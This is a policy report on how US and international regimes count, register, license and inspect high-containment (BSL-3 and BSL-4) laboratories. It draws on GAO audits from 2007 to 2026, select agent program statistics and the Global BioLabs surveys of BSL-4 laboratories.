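# High-containment laboratories that no licensing regime counts or inspects

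## What a high-containment laboratory is and which US rules reach it

A high-containment laboratory is built and run to keep dangerous microbes inside. Scientists use these laboratories to study diseases like tuberculosis and Ebola, test vaccines and drugs, and diagnose illnesses in people and cattle. The term covers the two highest of four containment levels, biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) and biosafety level 4 (BSL-4).

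The US federal government requires a laboratory to register if it holds any pathogen or toxin on a fixed list. A laboratory that holds none of them may have the same airlocks and filters, and may handle microbes that could kill its staff, without appearing in any federal record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found no agency that knows the total number of high-containment laboratories. No international body keeps a register either. Laws on the most advanced artificial intelligence systems now raise a similar question, because they apply only to developers above a set threshold of computing power or revenue, and it is unclear who would notice what developers below it do.

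### The four biosafety levels

Each level adds precautions to the one below. A training lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a harmless strain of *E. coli*, which a student can handle on an open bench, as its example for BSL-1. BSL-2 covers moderately hazardous microbes, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*. According to *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, a BSL-2 laboratory needs sinks, eyewash stations, doors that close and lock automatically, and a way to decontaminate waste.

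BSL-3 mainly adds protections against airborne infection. These laboratories handle microbes that can cause lethal disease when inhaled, and CDC gives the example of *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Researchers work inside ventilated cabinets, and the building draws air from the corridor into the laboratory to keep any leaked microbes inside. BiteSize Bio's *Entering your Lab*, an introduction for laboratory workers, describes an entrance through two self-closing doors, sometimes with a changing room between them.

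BSL-4 is for exotic microbes that spread through the air in a laboratory, often kill, and usually have no vaccine or treatment. CDC gives the Ebola and Marburg viruses as examples. Some BSL-4 laboratories confine all the work to gas-tight cabinets. In others, the staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply and shower on the way out.

No federal agency generally assigns a laboratory its biosafety level. ASPR says the level is based on a risk assessment of each experimental protocol, which considers the microbe, the procedures and the likely consequences of an infection. In practice the institution makes that assessment itself. Its own biosafety committee decides the level using a federal manual, according to Lab Manager's *Biosafety Compliance in Bioprocessing Labs*. This makes laboratories harder to count. A room built to BSL-3 may be used for BSL-2 work this year, and a "BSL-3"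 label on a university's website is the university's own description.

### Counting, registering, licensing and inspecting

A government can count, register, license or inspect laboratories, and discussions of oversight often fail to distinguish between these. Counting means establishing how many laboratories there are, which a survey or a search of published papers can do without the laboratories' cooperation. Registering means keeping an official list of facilities, which may only require each one to file a form. Licensing means that a laboratory needs permission to operate, and that an authority can withdraw that permission. Inspecting means sending someone to examine the laboratory in person.

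None of these guarantees the others. A country could register every laboratory and never visit one, and workplace inspectors can visit a laboratory after a complaint without having a list of laboratories. What US law calls "registration" for select agents (the pathogens and toxins on the federal list) is a fairly strict licence to hold particular agents. The United States has no general federal licence to run a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory.

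### Select agent registration

Congress passed the law behind the list in 2002, after the anthrax letters. CDC, in the health department, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, in the agriculture department, jointly run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program.

The health department's regulations, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005, with amendments up to August 2026), apply to laboratories that handle listed agents. No person or institution may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The certificate lasts at most three years. The department can refuse, suspend or revoke it, and a laboratory that loses it must stop using the agent at once. Federal officials may inspect a laboratory before they issue a certificate and may inspect it unannounced afterwards.

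The health department's own list has 36 entries, and a second list that it shares with the agriculture department has eight. The agriculture department also keeps its own lists for animal and plant diseases. These lists include most of the viruses that BSL-4 laboratories are built to study: Ebola, Marburg, Lassa, Nipah, Hendra, smallpox and several South American haemorrhagic fevers. An unregistered BSL-4 laboratory in the United States would therefore have to do without nearly all the viruses that such laboratories are built to study. The lists match the work of BSL-3 laboratories much less closely. They omit the tuberculosis bacterium, yellow fever virus and ordinary SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, but include ricin and other toxins, which cannot spread from person to person.

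The certificate is also limited to specific agents and activities at one physical location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings. The inspectors' authority extends to sites where regulated activities take place. A university could therefore have a registered BSL-3 laboratory on one floor and, on the floor above, a BSL-3 laboratory that the program has no reason to visit.

Some holders of listed agents need no certificate. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample is exempt if it reports the finding, keeps the material secure and, in most cases, destroys it or passes it to a registered laboratory within seven days. The rules also do not cover small quantities of toxins, or weakened strains that the department has excluded.

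The Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered entities for 2024. About 177 of them (77%) had BSL-3 laboratories, including those for animal work, and about 7 (3%) had BSL-4 laboratories. An entity is an institution or site that may run several laboratories, so these figures do not give the number of registered high-containment laboratories. Of the 230 entities, 36% were academic institutions, 29% were state and local governments or other non-federal public bodies, and 17% (about 39) were companies.

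The program actively monitors the entities it covers. That year it carried out 196 inspections: 119 by CDC, 24 by the agriculture department's service and 53 jointly. That is nearly one per entity, although some may have been inspected more than once. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It received 273 reports of releases, which include staff exposures at work, and none of the releases led to illness, death or spread outside the laboratory.

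More recent figures are incomplete. The newest annual report listed on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* is for 2024, although the list runs to the summer of 2026. A narrower document from the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) gives 164 final inspection reports for 2025, but seven of those concerned visits made in 2024, and reports on 12 visits from December 2025 were still pending. If each inspection produces one report, there were about 169 inspections in 2025. A lapse in federal funding limited the program's work for 43 days that autumn, which may account for some of the drop.

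Changes to the lists of regulated agents change which laboratories the rules cover. Three of the agents that entities most often registered with CDC in 2024 were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. None of the three is on the health department's lists in the current eCFR text. A laboratory that held *Brucella* and no other listed agent can now give up its certificate and the inspections that come with it, even if its building and work are unchanged.

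### The NIH Guidelines

A different set of rules is tied to research funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, publishes guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are, roughly, DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together or made chemically. The guidelines therefore cover most genetic engineering. The latest revision took effect on 30 September 2024 (NIH, 2024).

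The NIH Guidelines apply to a project only if it involves recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules and its institution receives NIH support for research involving such molecules. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of the agency's grant rules, requires every such project at a supported institution to comply, including those that a company or a foundation pays for.

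Despite their name, the NIH Guidelines bind an institution as a term of its grant. The penalty for breaking them is financial. NIH can suspend or end an award, or require its own prior approval for projects at the institution. It cannot use the Guidelines to close a laboratory that has no NIH funding.

Every covered institution must set up an institutional biosafety committee, which handles most of the daily oversight. The committee reviews whether an experiment's procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. The institution registers the committee with NIH, submits a roster of its members, and must publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025. According to NIH (2026), the committee needs the agency's approval before it lowers a project's containment level. Accidents must also be reported to NIH. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires an immediate report of even a potential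 exposure at BSL-3 and BSL-4.

NIH's register lists committees rather than laboratories. A committee may oversee a dozen BSL-3 laboratories or none, and its membership roster does not show which.

### The biosafety manual and workplace safety law

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual that CDC and NIH have published jointly since 1984, defines the four levels. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes it as the overarching guidance for biosafety practice in the United States. The manual has no legal force of its own, so nothing triggers a legal duty under it. The foreword to the 6th edition presents it as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", but acknowledges that some people use it as one.

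Other rules give the manual some weight. A laboratory that registers for select agents must write a biosafety plan. Under the regulations, it "should consider" BMBL and the NIH Guidelines when it does so, but the regulations do not require it to follow them. Its containment must be "sufficient", and the program's inspectors judge whether it is. In the Federal Register (2024), the agriculture department proposed explicit requirements for verifying that BSL-3 facilities work as they should, but only for registered ones. The health department's regulations contained no such provision as of August 2026.

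The remaining law is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a general workplace law that applies to laboratories because they have employees. It requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and inspectors can impose fines. Federal inspectors have no authority over employees of state and local governments, so staff at a public university have this protection only where the state runs an approved scheme of its own. A detailed federal standard covers microbes in blood, with extra provisions for laboratories that study HIV and hepatitis B, but no equivalent standard covers airborne infections, which are the main reason for building a BSL-3 laboratory. Employers don't have to tell the inspectors that they have such a laboratory. The Act protects people who work in the building but imposes no equivalent duty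 to those who live nearby.

### Four laboratories

Whether a laboratory comes to federal attention depends on which of these triggers it meets. The four cases below are invented, but the answers follow the lists and rules as they stood in August and September 2026.

| Laboratory | Select agent certificate | NIH Guidelines | BMBL | Workplace safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-funded university laboratory with *Francisella tularensis* | Required | Apply if it modifies the bacterium | Should consider it | Applies, but at a public university only in some states |
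| University laboratory growing unmodified tuberculosis bacteria | Not required | Do not apply to this work | Advisory | Applies, but at a public university only in some states |
| Privately funded company with yellow fever virus | Not required | Do not apply | Advisory | Applies |
| Clandestine store of pathogens | Required if any agent is on the list | Do not apply | Advisory | Applies if it has employees |

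*Francisella tularensis* causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever. It is on the health department's list and belongs to Tier 1, the agents under the tightest controls. Before the university can receive a vial, it must name a responsible official, submit its security, biosafety and incident plans, and obtain its certificate. Everyone with access must pass a security check by the Attorney General, and the program must authorise the shipment. The university must store the bacterium behind at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be able to hold until they do. If the scientists then insert a gene into the bacterium, their biosafety committee must review that experiment too.

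A laboratory in the same university might grow tuberculosis bacteria from patients' samples. CDC gives this as an example of work that needs BSL-3 containment, and tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Yet the bacterium is on neither list, and the NIH Guidelines do not cover the work because nobody has modified the bacterium. The same is true of a strain that resists the main drugs, if it was already resistant when it came from the patient. If a student adds a gene that makes the bacteria glow under a microscope, the project needs committee review, and any potential exposure in the laboratory must be reported to NIH immediately, although the glowing bacteria may be no more dangerous than the unmodified ones.

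Leaving tuberculosis off a list that Congress ordered with bioterrorism in mind is defensible, because the disease is slow, usually curable and already widespread. But the list is a poorer guide to which laboratories might infect their own staff. The tuberculosis laboratory may still face some other oversight. Many universities' own policies require their committees to review all work with dangerous microbes. If the laboratory applies for NIH funding, the agency asks its peer reviewers to look for biological hazards in the proposal. A draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would also bring unmodified human pathogens under its rules.

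That draft would not cover the company, because its coverage also depends on NIH funding. Yellow fever virus, another of BiteSize Bio's examples for BSL-3, is not on the list. Without NIH support, the company can grow and genetically alter the virus with no review by an outside committee and no duty to report an accident to NIH. It may well follow BMBL fully, since its insurer, landlord and scientists all have reasons to want that. Workplace law applies, although the inspectors have no particular reason to know that the laboratory exists. If the company imports the virus, it needs a permit from CDC, so one federal office may have a file on the company.

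Of the four, the company is the clearest case of a lawful high-containment laboratory that would not appear on a federal register. A single experiment can bring it under the rules, however. A company that studies ordinary SARS-CoV-2 needs no certificate, but if it plans to splice in the genes that made the original SARS virus virulent, it needs both a certificate and specific approval beforehand, because that hybrid is on the list.

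The clandestine store differs in kind from the other three. If it holds a listed agent, the law already forbids it, and a separate criminal statute covers anyone who keeps a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. The difficulty is detecting it, because the Select Agent Program learns about laboratories chiefly when they apply, and the owner of a secret store will not apply. If the store holds only unlisted pathogens, the owner has no duty to apply, and a prosecutor would have to show that the owner had no legitimate purpose.

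Listed agents can also end up outside the system without anyone hiding them. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a September 2026 CDC notice, select agents have turned up at least 100 times since 2003 at places not registered to hold them. Some were samples that a departing scientist had left behind. Others had obsolete names on their labels, or had sat in laboratories that stopped using them decades before the rules existed. CDC proposed a dedicated form for reporting such finds and an explicit duty to report them immediately.

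## What US government audits found, 2007 to 2026

After the anthrax letters of 2001, several US agencies paid for new high-containment laboratories, each to suit its own programs. By 2007, members of Congress were asking how many there were and which agency was keeping track. GAO has audited these laboratories repeatedly since then but has never found an agency responsible for keeping track of them, and the White House has turned down GAO's main proposal for creating one.

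### The 2007 survey of federal agencies

GAO sent a questionnaire to 12 federal departments and agencies that owned, used, regulated or funded high-containment laboratories. They included the health, agriculture, defence, justice and homeland security departments. GAO asked whether their missions included tracking all such laboratories, whether they needed to know how many were operating, and whether they knew. None of the 12 had that mission or knew how many laboratories were operating. GAO's chief technologist, Keith Rhodes, presented the replies to a House subcommittee in October 2007, in testimony published as *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*.

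Several agencies said they needed to know how many high-containment laboratories there were. The FBI wanted the number for forensic work. Intelligence officials later told GAO that if someone repeated the anthrax attacks, investigators would have to consider every place that could have prepared the material, including laboratories that hold no select agents. They said a determined scientist could easily take a small amount of a select agent from a registered laboratory and grow it in an unregistered one.

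Agencies are a good source on their own missions, so the survey is strong evidence that nobody was responsible. It could not show how many laboratories were missing from federal records, because the agencies surveyed had no such figure. The evidence is also old. GAO reprinted the same replies in 2009, and its 2014 testimony relied on earlier work.

Federal agencies kept some partial lists. The State Department listed certain high-containment laboratories as part of US commitments under the treaty that bans biological weapons. CDC and the agriculture department knew which laboratories had registered to handle select agents. In 2007 these included 1,356 BSL-3 laboratories, about two-thirds of them outside the federal government. GAO also found 15 BSL-4 laboratories in open sources, up from five before 2001, but the 15 included some that were still planned or under construction.

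Even a complete list would not have settled the total, because people count laboratories in different ways. CDC, for example, had two facilities with BSL-4 space, one with two separate laboratories and the other with four, so its count could be two or six. Experts told GAO that usable floor space would be a better measure, but that information was often unavailable.

### Growth in registered laboratories

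GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), the fullest of the audits, reports 1,362 registered BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, up from 415 in 2004. A table in the audit shows that growth alongside the resources of the CDC division that inspects them.

| Year | Entities with BSL-3 laboratories | BSL-3 laboratories | CDC inspectors | Division's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 150 | 415 | 25 | $14.2 million |
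| 2005 | 210 | 782 | 29 | $13.5 million |
| 2006 | 237 | 1,086 | 31 | $13.0 million |
| 2007 | 238 | 1,176 | 27 | $14.3 million |
| 2008 | 242 | 1,362 | 28 | $12.1 million |

The 1,362 laboratories are only those registered with CDC. The agriculture department had registered another 281 in 2008, which brings the total to 1,643. A footnote in GAO's 2013 report, however, describes the 1,362 as registered with both departments. The 1,356 in the 2007 testimony does include both departments' laboratories, so its similarity to the 1,362 doesn't mean that growth had stopped.

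Some of the growth may come from how institutions count laboratories. The number of laboratories per entity doubled, from 2.8 to 5.6, and each entity decides whether a "laboratory" is one room or a suite. But many new laboratories were also built. The number of BSL-3 laboratories in state public health systems rose from 69 in 2001 to 139 in 2003, and NIH's infectious disease institute paid for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities. Universities had the largest increase on CDC's register, from 120 laboratories to 474.

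CDC gained three inspectors over the same period, while the division's budget fell. GAO found no evaluation of how these changes affected the quality of oversight.

A case at Texas A&M University showed that an inspection could miss a worker's exposure to a pathogen. In February 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis after helping with an experiment that she was not authorised to join. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later but had no way of knowing about the exposure, because she had not yet fallen ill. After doctors diagnosed her, the university did not report the case until an advocacy group demanded its records. In 2008 it agreed to pay a $1 million fine. As a registered institution, Texas A&M was inspected and had a legal duty to report the case, whereas an unregistered laboratory would have had no such duty to CDC.

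### Laboratories outside the register

CDC officials believed they knew of every working BSL-4 laboratory in the country. There were seven in June 2009, and six more were planned or under construction. The officials reasoned that nobody would pay for such an expensive building without intending to use select agents, and anyone who used select agents had to register.

GAO pointed out that a BSL-4 laboratory without select agents did not have to register. Virginia was building a state laboratory in Richmond to BSL-4 standards. If its staff tested the building with harmless substitutes and then did all their diagnostic work with chemical reagents, gene probes and inactivated pathogens, the law would not require them to register. In its 2007 testimony, GAO had also listed five viruses that were not select agents but that the federal biosafety manual recommended handling at BSL-4. CDC therefore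 might not know of every BSL-4 laboratory. This was an inference from the rules. CDC knew about the Richmond laboratory, and GAO did not name any laboratory that CDC had missed.

CDC officials acknowledged that they did not know how many BSL-3 laboratories existed outside the register. Owners often built rooms to BSL-3 standards for future work and ran them at BSL-2 in the meantime.

To find out whether unregistered laboratories existed, GAO searched public sources for people likely to know, such as university biosafety officers. It invited 724 of them to complete an online questionnaire in April and May 2007, and 295 (41%) replied. Some respondents said their institutions had high-containment laboratories that had not registered because they did not work with select agents.

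The survey proved that such laboratories existed, which is all GAO claimed for it, but it cannot be used to estimate how many there were. GAO did not select the 724 people at random, several of them may have answered for the same institution, and the search may have missed some laboratories, especially those with no public presence.

Such laboratories could hold serious pathogens. GAO's list of unregulated microbes that typically needed BSL-3 included West Nile virus, hantavirus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the original SARS virus, which had caused an international outbreak in 2003. CDC did not propose making the SARS virus a select agent until July 2009, and it has since become one.

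### The proposal for a single responsible body

GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor choose a single entity to regularly evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. The entity would determine how much capacity the country had, and the number, location and purpose of the laboratories it needed. It would assess the laboratories' combined risk and decide what kind of oversight they required. It would also develop national standards for designing, building and running them.

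GAO proposed making an entity responsible for finding out what high-containment laboratories existed and whether the country needed them. It did not ask for licensing or a compulsory register. But to do the job properly, the entity would have needed some way to count the laboratories, including those that no federal program covered.

The agriculture department agreed with the recommendation. The health department accepted that knowing the location of every BSL-3 laboratory "could be beneficial", but noted that neither Congress nor the president had told any agency to find out. It also wrote that new reporting rules might burden private laboratories and would need federal money. GAO agreed on all of these points. The department did not estimate the burden or the cost, so its comments are not enough to judge whether they would have outweighed the benefit.

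The lack of a mandate was a poor reason to reject a proposal meant to supply one. The department made a better argument about planning. It said that laboratories last 50 years or more, while the need for them changes from year to year. It added that a university with a spare BSL-3 laboratory can start work quickly when a disease like SARS appears, and that agencies with different budgets and timetables would struggle to coordinate. It also suspected that some hospitals had too little containment for the work they did. These are fair objections to having a central body decide how many laboratories there should be, but not to counting the ones that exist. GAO replied that an evaluation would be of no use without that number.

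### Four incidents and the question of risk

GAO drew its evidence of danger from four incidents: the Texas A&M infection; the anthrax attack, for which the FBI had blamed a scientist at an army laboratory; a series of power failures at CDC in Atlanta; and a leak of foot-and-mouth virus near Pirbright in England, probably through broken drains.

All four accidents happened at well-known institutions. GAO chose them partly because a lot of information about them was available, which would rarely be true of an accident in a laboratory that no agency knew about. They are good evidence that established laboratories fail, but they don't show whether unregistered laboratories fail more or less often.

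In June 2007, lightning cut the power to a new BSL-4 building at CDC and stopped the fans that keep air flowing inwards. Builders had earlier severed a grounding cable without CDC's facility managers noticing. The building had not yet opened, so it held no pathogens and had no select agent registration. Officials from the select agent program told GAO that they had no action to take because the laboratory was not registered. The program inspected the laboratory in May 2008 and approved it that October.

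### The White House response

The National Security Council, the president's security advisers, sent no comments on the 2009 draft. Its staff later rejected the idea of a single entity. GAO's short follow-up, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), gives their stated reason, that allocating resources that way was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". When GAO asked what criteria they had used, they did not elaborate and referred further questions to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). GAO's tracking page dates the disagreement to 2012 and marks the recommendation "Closed – Not Implemented".

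OSTP officials told GAO that they did not want one entity to evaluate all high-containment laboratories because they considered the task too broad and cumbersome. They preferred periodic reviews of the country's biodefence research needs, which would consider laboratories among other resources. The dispute may have been partly a misunderstanding. OSTP first thought GAO wanted the entity to carry out the evaluations itself, and GAO explained that the entity could simply coordinate them.

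OSTP also disputed two of GAO's findings, including that the number of high-containment laboratories had grown. GAO answered that registered laboratories had increased from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010, or about 10%, and that no reliable source existed for the total. The increase in registrations doesn't necessarily mean that the total grew, because an existing laboratory joins the register when it acquires its first select agent. Without a reliable total, OSTP couldn't show that the number hadn't grown either.

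The second dispute was over whether more laboratories meant more risk. GAO argued that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so each additional one increases the chance of an accident somewhere. If *n* laboratories each have a probability *p* of a serious accident in a year, and their accidents are independent, the probability of at least one serious accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in a thousand, a value chosen only for illustration, that probability would be about 34% with 415 laboratories and about 74% with 1,362, although no individual laboratory had become more dangerous.

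The argument is sound if the older laboratories carry on as before. If new laboratories instead took over work from older, less safe ones, the average risk might fall enough to offset the larger number of laboratories. GAO did not say how large the increase in risk was, and it could not have done so without knowing how many laboratories there were or how often they had accidents.

GAO maintained in 2013 that its original recommendations were still valid, but it also sent OSTP two narrower ones that OSTP was willing to accept. The first was to ensure periodic assessments of biodefence research needs, including whether suitable laboratories existed. The second was to "examine the need" for national standards. Neither required anyone to count the laboratories or write a standard. That May, OSTP cited two published research roadmaps as examples of its assessments and reported that a working group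 was considering the question of standards. GAO marked both recommendations as implemented on that basis.

### Audits from 2014 to 2017

In June 2014 a CDC scientist failed to sterilise plates of anthrax bacteria and sent them to laboratories with weaker precautions, potentially exposing staff there. GAO's testimony to Congress the following month, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2014), was based mainly on its earlier work. It reported that there was still no federal entity responsible for planning and overseeing these laboratories as a whole, that laboratories did not universally follow the federal biosafety manual, and that oversight remained "fragmented and largely self-policing". GAO made no new recommendations.

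Two years later, GAO made 33 recommendations in *Federal Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, an audit of how federal departments managed their own high-containment laboratories. Most departments had safety policies that were incomplete or out of date, and senior officials did not routinely receive inspection results. GAO reported that six departments generally agreed with all the recommendations and two said that some required no further action. A department can at least find the laboratories it owns and order them to change, but the audit contains little about privately owned ones.

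Another 2016 GAO audit, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, examined inactivation, in which scientists kill a pathogen so that others can handle it with fewer precautions. If the process fails, a live select agent may reach a laboratory that isn't equipped for it, as the plates at CDC had shown. The health and agriculture departments accepted the audit's six recommendations, which included better reporting forms, clearer guidance and consistent enforcement. Most of these changes would be made through the Select Agent Program, so they would reach the laboratory that sent a sample more readily than an unregistered one that received it.

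By 2017 GAO's usual criticism of the system was that it was fragmented, which GAO defined in testimony that year as more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, working in the same broad area of national need. That definition fits a registered laboratory with several federal overseers, and GAO had separately audited inspections of registered entities for overlap and duplication. But it poorly describes the situation of a privately funded company with an unlisted pathogen, because no federal biosafety program covers such a company.

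### Privately funded research and the 58 recommendations

In January 2023, GAO repeated its 2009 proposal for a single entity to assess the country's high-containment laboratories, and this time explicitly included private research on pathogens with pandemic potential. The proposal appears in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of how the health department reviews research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are microbes that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful. The audit mainly covers research that the department funds, but the section containing the proposal deals with the department's limited oversight of privately funded work.

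The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes the repeated recommendation as one for the health department to carry out, though the original was addressed to the National Security Advisor. The difference matters because the health department has no general responsibility for other departments' laboratories. Its CDC regulates those that hold select agents, including the army's, but the department's review of pathogen research applies only to proposals for federal funding.

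GAO reported in January 2026 that the recommendation had still not been implemented as of December 2025, more than 16 years after it was first made. But the health department and other departments had implemented all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO had made to them over the past decade on the safety and security of pathogen research.

That is a success rate of 84%, but most of the 58 recommendations probably concerned laboratories that already had a federal owner or regulator. The two sets of recommendations from 2016 fit the tally's dates and subject, and if GAO included both, they account for 39 of the 58. The proposal for a single entity dates from 2009, so it is apparently not in the tally. The table tracks the recommendations most relevant to the gap between federal programs.

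| Year | What GAO asked for | Who was to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A single entity to evaluate all high-containment laboratories | National Security Advisor | Not implemented |
| 2009 | A clear definition of exposure to select agents, and a way to share lessons from accidents | Health and agriculture departments | Implemented |
| 2009 | Better control of select agent inventories | Health and agriculture departments | Implemented by the health department only |
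| 2009 | An evaluation of any new scheme for vetting staff reliability | Health and agriculture departments | Not implemented |
| 2013 | Periodic assessments of biodefence research needs | OSTP | Implemented |
| 2013 | An examination of the need for national standards | OSTP | Implemented |
| 2023 | Standard terms for identifying risky proposals, and more public information about reviews | Health department | Not implemented by December 2025 |

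Agencies left the gap between their programs open and fixed only some of the faults inside them. GAO tracked the three 2009 recommendations to the health and agriculture departments separately for each department, and closed three of the six resulting items as implemented and three as not implemented. Its standard could also be lenient. It accepted an anonymous hotline for reporting safety concerns as a way of sharing lessons from accidents, although a hotline mainly carries information to investigators, not to other laboratories.

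A simpler explanation is that agencies had the power to fix faults inside their own programs. CDC can rewrite its own definition of exposure, and a department can update the safety policy for laboratories it owns. No agency could make itself responsible for every laboratory in the country, so GAO had to take that proposal to the White House, where the staff did not want it. The one new recommendation in GAO's January 2026 report was again for a department. It asked the health department to publish more about how it reviews the risks of pathogen research that it funds or conducts, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

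## Independent surveys of BSL-4 laboratories worldwide

No international body keeps a list of BSL-4 laboratories, so Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University compiled one from public sources. They launched the Global BioLabs project in May 2021 and published a fuller count in early 2023. Other researchers were still using the 2023 data in late 2025, when Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025), in *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases and high containment laboratory leaks*, called it the most developed dataset on where these laboratories are. A separate count from 2025 is much higher, at 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries.

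### How the project builds its map

Countries define maximum containment differently, so Global BioLabs applies the World Health Organization (WHO) definition to all of them. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) sets out five steps for building the map. The researchers first collate a list from earlier studies and reports, then read each institution's website for details such as construction dates, publications and current research. Next they search the scientific literature and the internet for anything else about the listed laboratories. They contact the laboratories directly to confirm and complete the entries, and finally ask an international group of experts to review the dataset.

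The researchers had several earlier lists to draw on. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a map of major BSL-4 facilities using data from 2010 and 2011. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a worldwide total of 38, based on data from the same two years. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, from 2012, has a table of laboratories by country.

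Lists of BSL-4 laboratories differ partly because their compilers counted different things. In 2013, *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* reported eight BSL-4 laboratories in the European Union, counting only those that national regulators had approved. Those eight contained at least 20 separate units, so counting units would have more than doubled the total.

The method is better at checking known laboratories than at finding unknown ones. The second, third and fourth steps add detail about laboratories already on the list. If a laboratory appears in no earlier study or report, the researchers depend on an expert reviewer to notice it is missing. King's College London gives no estimate of how many laboratories the project might have missed.

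### Results from 2021 and 2023

Lentzos and Koblentz (2021), in *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens*, counted 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries, including some planned or under construction. By early 2023 the total had reached 69 in 27 countries. Of these, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned.

| Region | All, 2021 | All, 2023 | Operating, 2023 | Planned or under construction, 2023 |
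|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 25 | 26 | 24 | 2 |
| Asia | 13 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| North America | 14 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Oceania | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| South America | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 69 | 51 | 18 |

Asia accounted for seven of the ten additions. Between the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and early 2023, nine countries announced plans for 12 new BSL-4 laboratories, and five of the nine had never had one. India planned four, in addition to its existing two. Brazil and Côte d'Ivoire were among the countries that had a laboratory planned or under construction but none yet in operation.

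About three-quarters of the laboratories with known locations (46 of 62) were in urban areas, which the project defines as having more than 50,000 people within 2.5 miles. Of the 66 laboratories with known ownership, 41 were government public health laboratories, 13 were mainly for defence, ten belonged to universities and two were private.

BSL-4 laboratories vary widely in size. Of the 46 with floor-space data, 22 had less than 200 square metres, roughly the area of a singles tennis court, and nine had more than 1,000. The largest in 2021 was the Wuhan Institute of Virology, with 3,000 square metres. In 2013 the eight approved EU laboratories had about 1,800 square metres in total. A count of laboratories gives a small diagnostic unit the same weight as the Wuhan institute. Floor space would be a better measure of capacity, as experts had told GAO, but the project lacks this figure for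 a third of its entries.

### Growth and planned laboratories

The totals of 59 and 69 include planned laboratories, which hold no pathogens and cannot leak any, so about a quarter of the 2023 total posed no present risk. Some planned laboratories never open as intended. *Requirements for and Challenges Associated with BSL-4 Labs*, a 2012 National Academies workshop summary, includes a table of laboratories that local communities had prevented from operating at BSL-4.

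Yet the larger number has often appeared without that qualification. *Dangerous Risk Group-4 (RG-4) emergent viruses* (2023) gives 69 as the number of BSL-4 laboratories in the world. A map description in George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) contains the opposite mistake. It lists all 67 laboratories in the total at that time as under construction, although the article beneath it gives the correct breakdown.

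The choice of total also changes the apparent rate of growth. The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 with "only 25" about a decade earlier, which suggests that the number had nearly tripled. Comparing the 51 operating laboratories with the 38 from 2010 and 2011 gives an increase of about a third. Even that comparison is rough, because the older list may have included laboratories that had not opened or counted some sites more than once. It included ten in the United States, whereas CDC had told GAO that seven were operating there in mid-2009.

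There is good evidence that the number of BSL-4 laboratories has grown over the longer term. Koblentz (2023) told a House subcommittee in *Biosafety and Risky Research* that three-quarters of them had opened since 2000. He attributed the first building boom to the anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003. The exact share is less certain, because in 2021 the project had no founding date for about 20 of its 59 laboratories.

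Some of the increase between 2021 and 2023 may also reflect a wider search. According to Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity*, the researchers said at the project's launch that they wanted to extend it to BSL-4 laboratories working only on animal diseases. The 2023 count includes seven of these. If the researchers added any already existing ones after 2021, those additions raised the total without new construction.

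Planned laboratories belong in the dataset because they show where oversight will soon be needed. A country with no suitable law has several years to pass one before its first laboratory opens.

### Why BSL-4 laboratories are easy to find

BSL-4 laboratories are easier to count than almost any other kind. They are expensive to build, and governments usually fund and announce them. King's College London notes that they are not secret and nearly all have websites. Their scientists publish papers, although only 45% of the operating laboratories link to those papers from their own sites. Private ownership, which can leave a US laboratory outside most federal biosafety rules, is rare at this level.

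The project has therefore probably found most of the large, openly acknowledged BSL-4 laboratories. It would be less likely to find a secret military laboratory, which would have no website and publish nothing. Some laboratories are also hard to classify. Popular Science cites laboratories that could upgrade to BSL-4 in a crisis and mobile units that might be used in an outbreak. Whether to include them depends on the definition of a BSL-4 laboratory.

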